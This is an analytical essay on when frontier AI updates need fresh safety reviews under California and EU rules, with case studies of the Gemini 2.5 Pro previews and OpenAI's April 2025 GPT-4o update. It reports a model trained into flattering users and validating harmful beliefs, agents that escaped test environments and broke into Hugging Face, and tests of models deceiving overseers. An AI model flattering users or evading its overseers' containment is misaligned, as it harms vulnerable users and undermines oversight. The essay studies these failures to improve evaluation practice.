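California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing a system card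 that contains this information.

The section does not define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer must follow that framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its justification for the change within 30 days.

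This approach has some merit, because fixed multiples of compute turned out to be a poor measure of risk, and a definition written in 2025 might have dated just as badly. A published rule also lets outsiders compare the company's conduct with it. But a precise rule is easier to break than a vague one, so the law gives companies a reason to be vague. The law also sets no minimum for testing an update. The report summarises assessments that the developer carried out under its own framework, so if the framework does not call for an assessment, there may be little to summarise.

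OpenAI published a framework in May 2026 in response to the California law, but the framework does not use the words "substantially modified". OpenAI says that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches, but its rules for updating a report apply only to models covered by the EU's Act. A reader can't tell from this which updates will get a transparency report in California. Unless OpenAI explains its method elsewhere, it seems to have left out something the law requires. Its practice is better than its written rule, since it published safety reports for its updates to GPT-5.6 in August and GPT-6 Luna in October.

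Google and Anthropic could use the capability tests in their own frameworks for this purpose. Google's test is closer to what California requires, because it compares versions of the same model. Anthropic compares a model with all those it has already analysed, so its test could miss a small model that most people would call substantially modified. Both companies wrote these tests to decide when a model needs more analysis, and neither test would detect a modification that changed a model's behaviour but not its capabilities.

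### New prompts and changes in behaviour

Suppose a developer retrains a model to be warmer, and the result flatters its users. The European Commission's Code covers changes in a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, and it lists a tendency to manipulate or deceive as a possible source of risk. But flattery is hard to link to a systemic risk. All signatories must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale hacking, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. The Code describes harmful manipulation as a strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, and a chatbot that praises bad business plans does not fit that description.

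Signatories also have to consider other systemic risks, and the Code mentions public mental health as an example. A popular model that encourages delusions could harm many people, and the Code treats a model's reach as relevant. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker chatbots can flatter people too. A developer would have good reason to run lighter tests on such an update, but without evidence of harm it could probably defend not running a full assessment. However, serious harm to someone's mental health counts as a serious incident, which the developer has to report within 15 days and which may be a ground for reassessing the model.

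The Code also requires the developer to include the system prompt in its Model Report. Editing the prompt makes that part of the report outdated, but the developer has to update the report only if the edit materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risks. Telling the model to keep its answers short would not undermine those reasons, but telling it to answer hacking questions it used to refuse might well do so, even though the weights had not changed. Grok's instruction to match other people's tone is a harder case, because the Code lists hateful and radicalising content among its examples of risks to consider, but producing such content does not take an advanced model.

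Under SB 53, a new prompt probably does not make a model "substantially modified". Retraining a model to be warmer could, but only if the developer's own definition includes changes in behaviour. Even then, the risk summaries would cover only catastrophic risk. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A sycophantic model could harm thousands of people in separate conversations without causing such an incident.

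### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission could not enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models during their first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to add safeguards or recall a model.

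The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If a company's information is insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model, so in principle it could test an updated version without relying on the developer's results.

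The questions about monitoring matter most for updates, because monitoring is how a developer would discover that a released version behaves worse than expected. Companies that have not signed the Code may face more such questions, including about modifications, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. In one case, more than 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that formal investigations were possible and that several American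 states were already investigating.

These incidents matter for reassessment even if nobody had modified the models. Under the Code, a serious incident can be a ground for updating the Model Report, even when it involves a similar model from another company. Other developers with comparably capable models therefore had reason to check whether the Hugging Face attack undermined their own assessments.

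As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer or opened a case about an update. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. The AI Office may also need more staff. When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. Virkkunen said companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The press is much less likely to report on an update that a developer decided not to reassess than on an incident.

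## Choosing which tests to repeat: the Gemini 2.5 Pro previews

The frameworks and the law leave developers to decide which tests to repeat after an update. Google had to decide this several times in spring 2025, when it released four versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in twelve weeks. It repeated some tests, carried over the results of others, and published enough detail for outsiders to check much of its reasoning.

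| Version | Release | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 03-25 | 25 March | Model card on 16 April, 22 days later |
| 05-06 | 6 May | Revised card on 9 May, three days later |
| 06-05 | 5 June | Technical report on 17 June, 12 days later |
| General release | 17 June | Technical report the same day, model card updated 27 June |

### A model card three weeks after the model

Google described the March version as its most capable model yet but released it without a model card. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) list three sets of promises that this omission seemed to break. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report, including safety evaluations, on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in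 May 2024.

Google told the reporters on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". Google DeepMind's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out two weeks later. It lists tests for dangerous capabilities among the evaluations carried out, but gives no results from them. Google said it would publish a detailed technical report "once per model family", after general release, and that a separate report on dangerous capabilities was coming soon.

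Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had a new policy of withholding the results until the full release. Google replied that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). In August, 60 UK parliamentarians made the same accusation in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, and Google again said it was meeting its commitments.

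Reporting once per family has some merit, because previews are meant to change and a long report on each one would be out of date within weeks. But people use previews, and Google was offering this one widely to American college students. Google published the technical report on 17 June and ended support for the May preview on 19 June, so anyone who waited for the full report before using that version would have had two days left. Bankston also worried that Google would stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the model they came from, and the experiments with insecure code suggest his concern was justified.

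Google published more than its policy required. By 9 May it had added dangerous-capability results to the card and stated which version each result came from. It did not give the test dates, so outsiders still can't tell whether it finished the tests before 25 March.

### How an alert threshold lets a developer skip tests

In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025, revised 9 May), Google relies on its safety buffer, the gap between an alert threshold and the higher capability threshold. If a model scores below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next scheduled test will reach the capability threshold. A preview released before then needs no new test for that risk unless Google sees an exceptional jump in capability.

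The assumption no longer justifies waiting once a model reaches the alert threshold, because the model is then closer to the capability threshold by an unknown amount. Google had relied on its tests of Gemini 2.0 to conclude that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any capability threshold. The March version did not reach one, but it did reach the alert threshold for hacking, which gives early warning of a model that could cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. Google thought that revisions in the next few months could reach the capability threshold, and it promised to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

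The alert worked as intended, because it went off before the model became dangerous by Google's definition. It also meant that Google could not use the March hacking results to clear the next preview, which arrived in May, six weeks after the March version.

### What Google repeated in May

Google repeated some of its hacking tests and marked the other areas "N/A" for the May version.

| Risk area | March version | May version |
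|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Below the alert threshold | N/A |
| Hacking, main benchmark | 21 of 48 challenges, alert threshold reached | 22 of 48 challenges |
| Hacking, older tests | 86 of 102 challenges | Not reported |
| Automating AI research | Average of 0.73 on RE-Bench, below the alert threshold | N/A |
| Deceiving its overseers | 2 of 5 stealth tasks and 2 of 11 situational awareness tasks, below the alert threshold | N/A |

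Google justified every "N/A" by saying that the May version was unlikely to reach the capability threshold because the March version had not reached the alert threshold. The strength of this reason depends on what the update improved. On general benchmarks, the May version scored higher than the March version in programming (75.6% on LiveCodeBench, up from 70.4%) but slightly lower on hard science questions (83.0%, down from 84.0%) and Humanity's Last Exam (17.8%, down from 18.8%).

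These scores support carrying over the weapons results, because a model that has become no better at science has probably not become much better at explaining how to make a pathogen. They are less reassuring about AI research, because RE-Bench consists of machine learning programming tasks and Google had improved the model's programming. Of the non-hacking tests Google skipped, RE-Bench was probably the one most worth repeating. The model may have been well below the alert threshold, since Gemini 3.1 Pro later averaged 1.27 and was still below it. But Google did not publish the threshold, so readers in May could not check.

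In the same card, Google corrected the March version's RE-Bench figures after recalculating them using the method of METR, the research group that created the benchmark. The correction did not change Google's conclusion, but it shows a weakness of carrying results over. Any mistake in the old result then affects the assessments of both models.

Google did repeat its automated checks of ordinary safety. It reports each result as the percentage-point difference from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the first three checks a lower number means fewer violations, and on the last two a higher number is better.

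| Check | March version, as reported in April | March version, as reported in May | May version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | −3.6 | −7.0 | −8.6 |
| Harmful text in several languages | −2.1 | −2.14 | −1.87 |
| Harmful answers about images | −4.2 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 | +7.9 |
| Following instructions safely | +12.6 | +4.3 | +10.9 |

The figures for the March version changed because Google had improved the tests and ran both versions on the new ones. The May version did better than the March version on the same image test, but someone who compared its result with the one published in April would have concluded that the model had got worse. The only decline was a small one in the multilingual check.

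Google also has staff outside the development team run separate checks before release. It reports that these staff tested the May version for child safety and found low violation rates, similar to those of the March version. It gives their findings on its other content policies only for the March version.

### What 48 challenges can show

The hacking benchmark has 8 easy challenges, 28 medium and 12 hard. The March version solved 6 easy, 11 medium and 4 hard challenges, and the May version solved 5, 13 and 4. Google concluded that the two versions performed about equally well. That fairly describes the scores, but the scores are much weaker evidence that the two versions were equally good at hacking.

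Suppose the challenges are a random sample of all the hacking tasks that matter. The March version solved 43.75% of them and the May version 45.8%, a difference of 2.1 percentage points. If each version had faced its own sample of n challenges, the standard error of the difference would be

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With n = 48 this comes to about 10 points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 22. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the usual level of significance, Google would have needed a true rise of about 28 points, or from 21 challenges to about 34.

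That is too pessimistic because both versions faced the same challenges, so the uncertainty depends on how many results changed between the two runs. The scores at each level of difficulty imply at least three changes (one easy challenge lost and two medium ones gained). If there were only three, the interval narrows to between −5 and +9 points. If there were eleven, with six challenges gained and five lost, it is between −11 and +16. Google would know the number of changes, but it published only the totals.

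The hard challenges matter most because Google considers them the most representative of real attacks, but there are only twelve. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, an improvement on 4 out of 12 is statistically significant under a standard exact test only if the new version solves at least 10. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 in November, by which time Google's figure for the Gemini 2.5 models was 6. Google treated this as a major advance, and surely it was, but under the same test a rise from 6 to 11 falls just short of significance. A developer that waited for a significant result on so few challenges could miss nearly any change it cared about.

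The scoring also discards information. Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of many attempts, so a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts gets the same credit as one that succeeds every time. The score also depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt has a 45% chance of solving the challenge in 30 attempts, 64% in 50 and 98% in 200. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the number of attempts ranges from 10 to 200, depending on the model and the difficulty. To compare two versions fairly, a developer has to give them the same number of attempts. It would learn more, without running more attempts, by also comparing how often each version succeeds on each challenge.

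This doesn't show that Google was wrong to release the May preview. A model that can solve 4 of 12 hard challenges is still some way from being able to cut the cost of major attacks tenfold, and later models with much higher scores were still below the capability threshold. But readers could easily read too much into "performs roughly as well", because the test could have missed a large change.

### Four versions behind one assessment

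The June preview seems to have been a broader improvement than May's. In the announcement quoted in *Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0506 to 0605*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it was better at coding, reasoning, science and mathematics. It also gained 24 points on a public leaderboard where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. On the leaderboard's scale, a 24-point lead means that people would prefer the newer version only about 53% of the time.

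Twelve days later Google published *Gemini 2.5*, its technical report on the whole model family. In the hacking results, labelled "up to version 06-05", the number of challenges solved had risen to 27 of 48, including 6 of the 12 hard ones. The scores on the older hacking tests also differed from March's, so Google had evidently repeated both sets of tests. Google again found the model above the alert threshold and below the capability threshold.

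The evidence on other risks was older. The tests of stealth and situational awareness were run on the March version. The summary of the weapons assessment repeats the March wording almost exactly, so it is hard to tell whether Google redid the assessment. Outside groups spent several weeks testing the May preview for hacking, weapons, deception and social harms, but Google says they did not test the final version. The assessment of the model that customers could rely on from 17 June therefore drew on tests of at least three versions.

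Some of this is unavoidable, because the June preview replaced the May one after 30 days, and outside testers who need several weeks will usually finish after the developer has released a newer version. The general release was probably the smallest problem, since Google had presented the June preview as the last step before it. If two versions have the same weights, the capability results for one apply to the other. The larger gap was between the March and June previews. There was good reason to carry over the weapons results in May, when the science scores had slipped, but less reason in June, when Google was advertising better science performance.

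### How Google tested later versions

Google handled this gap better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It ran its full set of weapons tests on an earlier version that was similar to the final one. General benchmarks showed no material difference between the two, but as a precaution Google ran a few more weapons tests on the final version and found no change that would call for a full repeat. It also ran the hard hacking challenges, RE-Bench and the manipulation study on the final version. It relied on results from the earlier version alone for stealth and situational awareness.

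Google had also changed its hacking tests. It retired the older ones because they added little to the main benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro could already solve nearly all of the easiest set and hardly any of the hardest, so neither set could show much about moderate changes in ability. Google expected models to become too capable for the main benchmark too, so it built 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro then solved almost every hard challenge on the main benchmark, which could no longer show how far the model was from the capability threshold. Its failure to complete any of the 13 new challenges from start to finish was therefore important evidence.

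Developers can change their alert thresholds. In August 2025, Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for weapons. It revised its framework in September, and in November it found the newer Gemini 3 Pro below the revised threshold. Google says the new framework reflects real-world harm more accurately, which may well be right. Still, whether a model is "below the alert threshold" depends on both the model and the version of the threshold, so a developer that changes the threshold needs to review its old results before reusing them.

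Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview on 19 February 2026, as it had the Gemini 2.5 Pro versions the year before. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the model's card under the same date. Google built the model on Gemini 3 Pro but repeated the full evaluation and added further hacking tests. In May 2025, it had instead carried over the results from an earlier model.

The size of the gains probably justified the difference in treatment. The May 2025 preview had improved at programming and slipped a little elsewhere. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better across a wide range of tests. TechInformed's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* reports that the model scored 33.5% on APEX-Agents, a set of long tasks like those bankers, consultants and lawyers do, compared with 18.4% for its predecessor.

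Google still took one shortcut. In every area except hacking, the results in the card come from Deep Think mode. This saves work, and a safe result also covers the ordinary mode if Deep Think is at least as capable. But in hacking, the only area where Google DeepMind reports on both modes, Deep Think showed no higher capability even with a lot of extra computing. The shortcut is probably safe for knowledge of weapons, where the ordinary mode has no obvious advantage. For tasks where the model has to act over many steps, a few tests in the ordinary mode would be an easy way to check whether the shortcut is safe.

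### A method for choosing tests

The Gemini cases suggest that a developer should start with the last version that had a full assessment and list, for each risk, the version tested, the result and how far it was from the alert threshold. The developer should then run general benchmarks on the new version to see where it has improved, and use the list and the benchmark results together to choose which tests to repeat.

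| Last result for this risk | What has changed since | What to run on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Well below the alert threshold | No gain in related skills | Nothing, carry the result over |
| Well below the alert threshold | Gains in related skills | One or two sensitive tests |
| Close to the alert threshold or above it | Any further training, or better tools | All the tests for that risk |
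| Ordinary safety and behaviour | Any further training, or a new system prompt | The standard checks, on both versions |

Judging whether a score is "well below" the alert threshold has to allow for the size of the test. A model that solves 4 of 12 challenges scores 33%, but its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 61%, so the developer could not be confident that it was below a threshold of 50%. Comparing the top of the plausible range with the threshold is safer, and also gives developers a reason to write more challenges.

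A test is sensitive if the old version neither failed nor passed nearly all of it. The developer should run the test with the same tools and number of attempts as before, and should decide beforehand what result would be worrying. If the test has changed, the developer has to run the new test on the old version as well.

Ordinary safety checks are in a separate row because capability thresholds don't apply to them. They also take few resources to run, and a reasoning benchmark can't replace them, as the case of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think showed.

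Under this method, Google would have repeated all of its hacking tests in May 2025, instead of only some, and would also have run RE-Bench. In June, Google would have added some biology questions because the model had improved at science, and probably a few of the stealth and situational awareness tasks because it had improved at reasoning. For the general release, Google would only have needed to confirm that the model was the same as the June preview, and to repeat the ordinary checks if the filters or system prompt had changed.

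Repeating only some tests depends on the last full assessment still describing the model reasonably well. A developer should therefore abandon this approach after a new foundational training run, or after a jump on a sensitive test that the update was not meant to cause. Such a jump means the developer no longer understands what its training did and has little basis for saying which other results still hold. If a model reaches an alert threshold in a new area, the developer needs at least a complete assessment of that area. It also needs to check the other areas again, because whatever raised one capability may have raised the rest.

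A series of small changes can also warrant a full assessment. The model solved one more hacking challenge in May than in March, and five more in June than in May. Neither increase would look alarming on its own, but together they took the score from 21 challenges to 27 in ten weeks, and the model had already passed the alert threshold.

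## Reviewing behaviour before launch: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer that only repeats its existing tests can miss problems they don't measure. When OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it had no launch test for sycophancy, and the update did well on nearly everything the company measured. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after it had reached all users.

OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, later described the argument inside the company. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

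### How the new reward could favour flattery

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tested them with some users. The version that users liked best became known inside OpenAI as HH. It combined changes that staff had tested separately, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data.

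One of these changes was a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI hasn't said what that signal measures or how much weight each signal had.

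A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose training uses only two signals, where P is an answer's score on the primary signal, U is its score from user ratings, and w is the share of the total reward that depends on ratings. The total is

R = (1 − w) × P + w × U

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on P and 0.5 on U, while a flattering one scores 0.6 on P and 0.9 on U. If w is 0.2, the honest answer's combined score is 0.74 and the flattering one's is 0.66, so training favours the honest answer. Training favours the flattering answer once w exceeds one third. At a w of 0.4, for example, the flattering answer scores 0.72 and the honest one 0.68.

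Suppose two teams each propose a change that moves a fifth of the weight towards what users like. Either change alone raises w to 0.2 and passes its test. Together they raise w to 0.4, and the merged model learns to flatter. Real training uses more signals, but they can combine in the same way.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Users' ratings may not have been entirely new to training. OpenAI described them in its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, as a regular part of how it teaches its models, but in its second post it called the reward based on them an additional signal. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed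 to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years.

### What each review stage measured

| Stage | What it measured | What it found in April | Could it block the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results | OpenAI doesn't describe them as blocking |
| Expert "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it at length | Some testers thought it felt slightly off | Not by themselves |
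| Safety tests | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem that stopped the launch | Yes |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked the update | No fixed rule, but the good result decided the launch |

In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version, leaves others on the old one and compares the results. OpenAI had two further stages, tests for catastrophic risks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), but used them mainly for models that might be frontier models. Its Preparedness Framework would not have helped, because flattery would not raise any of the risks it tracked.

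The safety tests were the only stage in the table with clear power to stop the update, and they mostly checked whether the model refused harmful requests from malicious users. Sycophancy is a different problem because it can harm users who mean no harm, for example when the model agrees that their family is against them or that they should quit their job tonight. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

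The offline tests covered personality and their results were good, but OpenAI later decided that the tests had not been broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy. It had research projects on related problems, such as models that mirror their users and people who rely on models emotionally, but had not yet made them part of its launch process. Anthropic, by contrast, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

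The A/B test had a different weakness, which was that OpenAI judged the model partly by its ratings after training it partly to earn good ones. A favourable result was evidence that the training had worked, but it couldn't show whether the model had earned those ratings by being more helpful or by flattering people. To tell the difference, OpenAI would have needed a measure that the training had not directly rewarded, such as whether the advice was sound.

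Four employees told the Times that people who tried HH were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. OpenAI already had some reason not to treat a rise in use as clearly good news. In autumn 2024 its researchers had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't prove that heavy use caused the problems, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

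A small test is also poor at finding rare harms. If none of n users comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. OpenAI hasn't published the size of its A/B test, but if 10,000 people had taken part with no serious cases, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. That would mean 150,000 people among ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. This calculation also assumes that OpenAI would have noticed any serious cases, but at the time it did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

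### Why the testers' objection lost

According to OpenAI, its expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The Times reported that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

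The two accounts may be compatible if OpenAI meant only that sycophancy was not formally part of the hands-on testing. But the Times account suggests that at least some staff had identified the problem quite precisely before launch.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test scores because a few experts disliked it. It launched the update, for understandable reasons. The favourable data came from actual users, while the objection came from a small team and was partly a matter of taste. Nearly any change of personality will bother somebody, so a company that blocked an update whenever someone had a vague feeling against it would lose many good ones.

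None of the favourable data was relevant to the objection. Maths tests don't measure flattery. Users would probably have liked HH whether it was sycophantic or simply better, so their approval gave OpenAI almost no help in telling which it was. The only evidence about whether HH was sycophantic was the testers' unease, and it was weak.

Habit may also have influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI had released an update in August 2024 because users tended to prefer it, and admitted in the release notes that it could not say exactly how the answers had changed. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team. In Willison's view, OpenAI's biggest mistake was to put automated tests and A/B results ahead of the vibe checks.

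OpenAI's own written standards supported the testers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, had a section against sycophancy. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), he said it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from those the company wanted.

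### From launch to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | It completes the rollout, and chief executive Sam Altman announces better "intelligence and personality" |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI decides to withdraw the update and edits the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | The rollback begins, and staff gather to find the cause |
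| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the earlier version by morning, and paying users are due to follow later that day |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its fuller explanation |

OpenAI told users very little about the update. The release notes of 25 April mentioned better memory handling, stronger problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive. Neowin (2025) reported that OpenAI shared no new benchmark results because the improvements were hard to quantify. By 26 April, Altman had admitted that the model "glazes" (flatters) "too much", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

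The edit to the system prompt was itself a rapid change to a live model. Willison (2025) compared the two versions, which a hacker had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt instructed the model to try to match the user's "vibe" and tone. The new one instructed it to be warm but honest, and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the original system message had caused unintended behaviour and that the company had found a fix.

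Many people took this as proof that the line about vibes had caused the problem. OpenAI later said the line was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been there much longer. So in the first days, even an OpenAI employee gave the public a misleading idea of the cause.

A new prompt could also fix only part of the problem. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights and a company can't simply switch it off. Adler warned that telling a model not to flatter may only teach it to avoid noticeable flattery. A patched model could then look better in casual use while still giving bad advice.

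Even so, the patch was probably the right decision. Hundreds of millions of people were already using the sycophantic model, and OpenAI wanted to do the full rollback slowly enough to keep the service stable. Engineers could also have reversed a bad edit quickly. But OpenAI doesn't describe any test of the new wording in either post, and a badly written patch could have caused a second problem.

The rollback restored a version from late March, known inside OpenAI as GG, which had problems of its own. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. The problems may have started even earlier, since company leaders had begun to receive emails in March from people who thought ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries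 of the universe to them.

### Harms that users and lawsuits allege

The best-known complaints about HH concerned absurd praise. One user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. More seriously, OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, behaviour that the company linked to mental health risks.

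The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases cover a much longer period than the few days when HH was in use, and a journalist cannot tell from a conversation what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot.

Most of the lawsuits concern GPT-4o in general. In November 2025 lawyers filed seven suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the lawyers claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. In December the estate of a woman whose son had killed her and then himself also sued. The estate claims that OpenAI deliberately engineered GPT-4o to be "emotionally expressive and sycophantic" from its introduction in May 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

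The dates make it hard to blame these harms on the April update. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents sued in August 2025, died before OpenAI released the update. Lawdragon (2026) puts his death less than three weeks before the rollback. Another plaintiff, Jacquez, says he was already in psychosis in April 2025. His complaint connects a further decline to a separate upgrade that let ChatGPT refer to all his past conversations, according to Futurism's *Reality Break*.

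Two other lawsuits concern events after the rollback. According to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, Sam Nelson's parents allege that GPT-4o gave him dangerous advice about combining drugs on 31 May 2025. Another family claims that the model advised their daughter, who died in February 2026, to reduce and then stop her epilepsy medicine. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) notes that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after she died. In both cases, OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an older version of ChatGPT and that its newer safeguards are better.

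A California court agreed in February 2026 to handle twelve of the cases together. By June there were at least 18, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists basic questions still open, including whether the law should treat a chatbot as a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. In April a federal judge let a related case about the murder-suicide continue. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he ruled only on whether it could run alongside a similar case in a state court and made no finding about what ChatGPT had done.

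State governments have made similar claims. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General described sycophancy as a design feature particularly dangerous for adolescents. Eight more states sued on 14 October, alleging among other things that ChatGPT's agreeable manner can reinforce dangerous beliefs. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) adds that nobody has proved these allegations in court. An OpenAI spokesperson said no system was perfect and the company would keep improving its protections, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

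If even some of the allegations are true, the problem was much larger than one bad update.

### How researchers measure sycophancy

Researchers measure sycophancy in several ways that don't all capture the same thing. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three of them on open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training.

SycEval tests whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure. The model answers 500 maths and 500 medical questions. When it is right, the tester disputes the answer in four increasingly forceful ways, the last with a citation. The score is how often the model switches to a wrong answer.

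The second test, from Perez and colleagues, measures agreement with the user's opinions. A simulated user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question of politics, philosophy or language research. The score is how often the model picks the position that matches the user's views.

ELEPHANT tests whether a model protects the user's self-image. It includes 3,027 open-ended requests for advice and 2,000 posts from an online forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A second model checks whether each answer validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Human answers to the same questions provide a comparison.

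The table gives each model's percentage score after training on example answers, followed by its score at the end of all training. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 53.4 → 42.6 | 60.5 → 67.9 | 50.9 → 45.7 |
| Opinions | 91.8 → 91.7 | 79.6 → 93.5 | 84.8 → 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | 76.6 → 74.5 | 83.9 → 86.8 | 74.5 → 74.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that training on people's preferences is probably not the main source of sycophancy. The models had already acquired most of it from initial training and example answers. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

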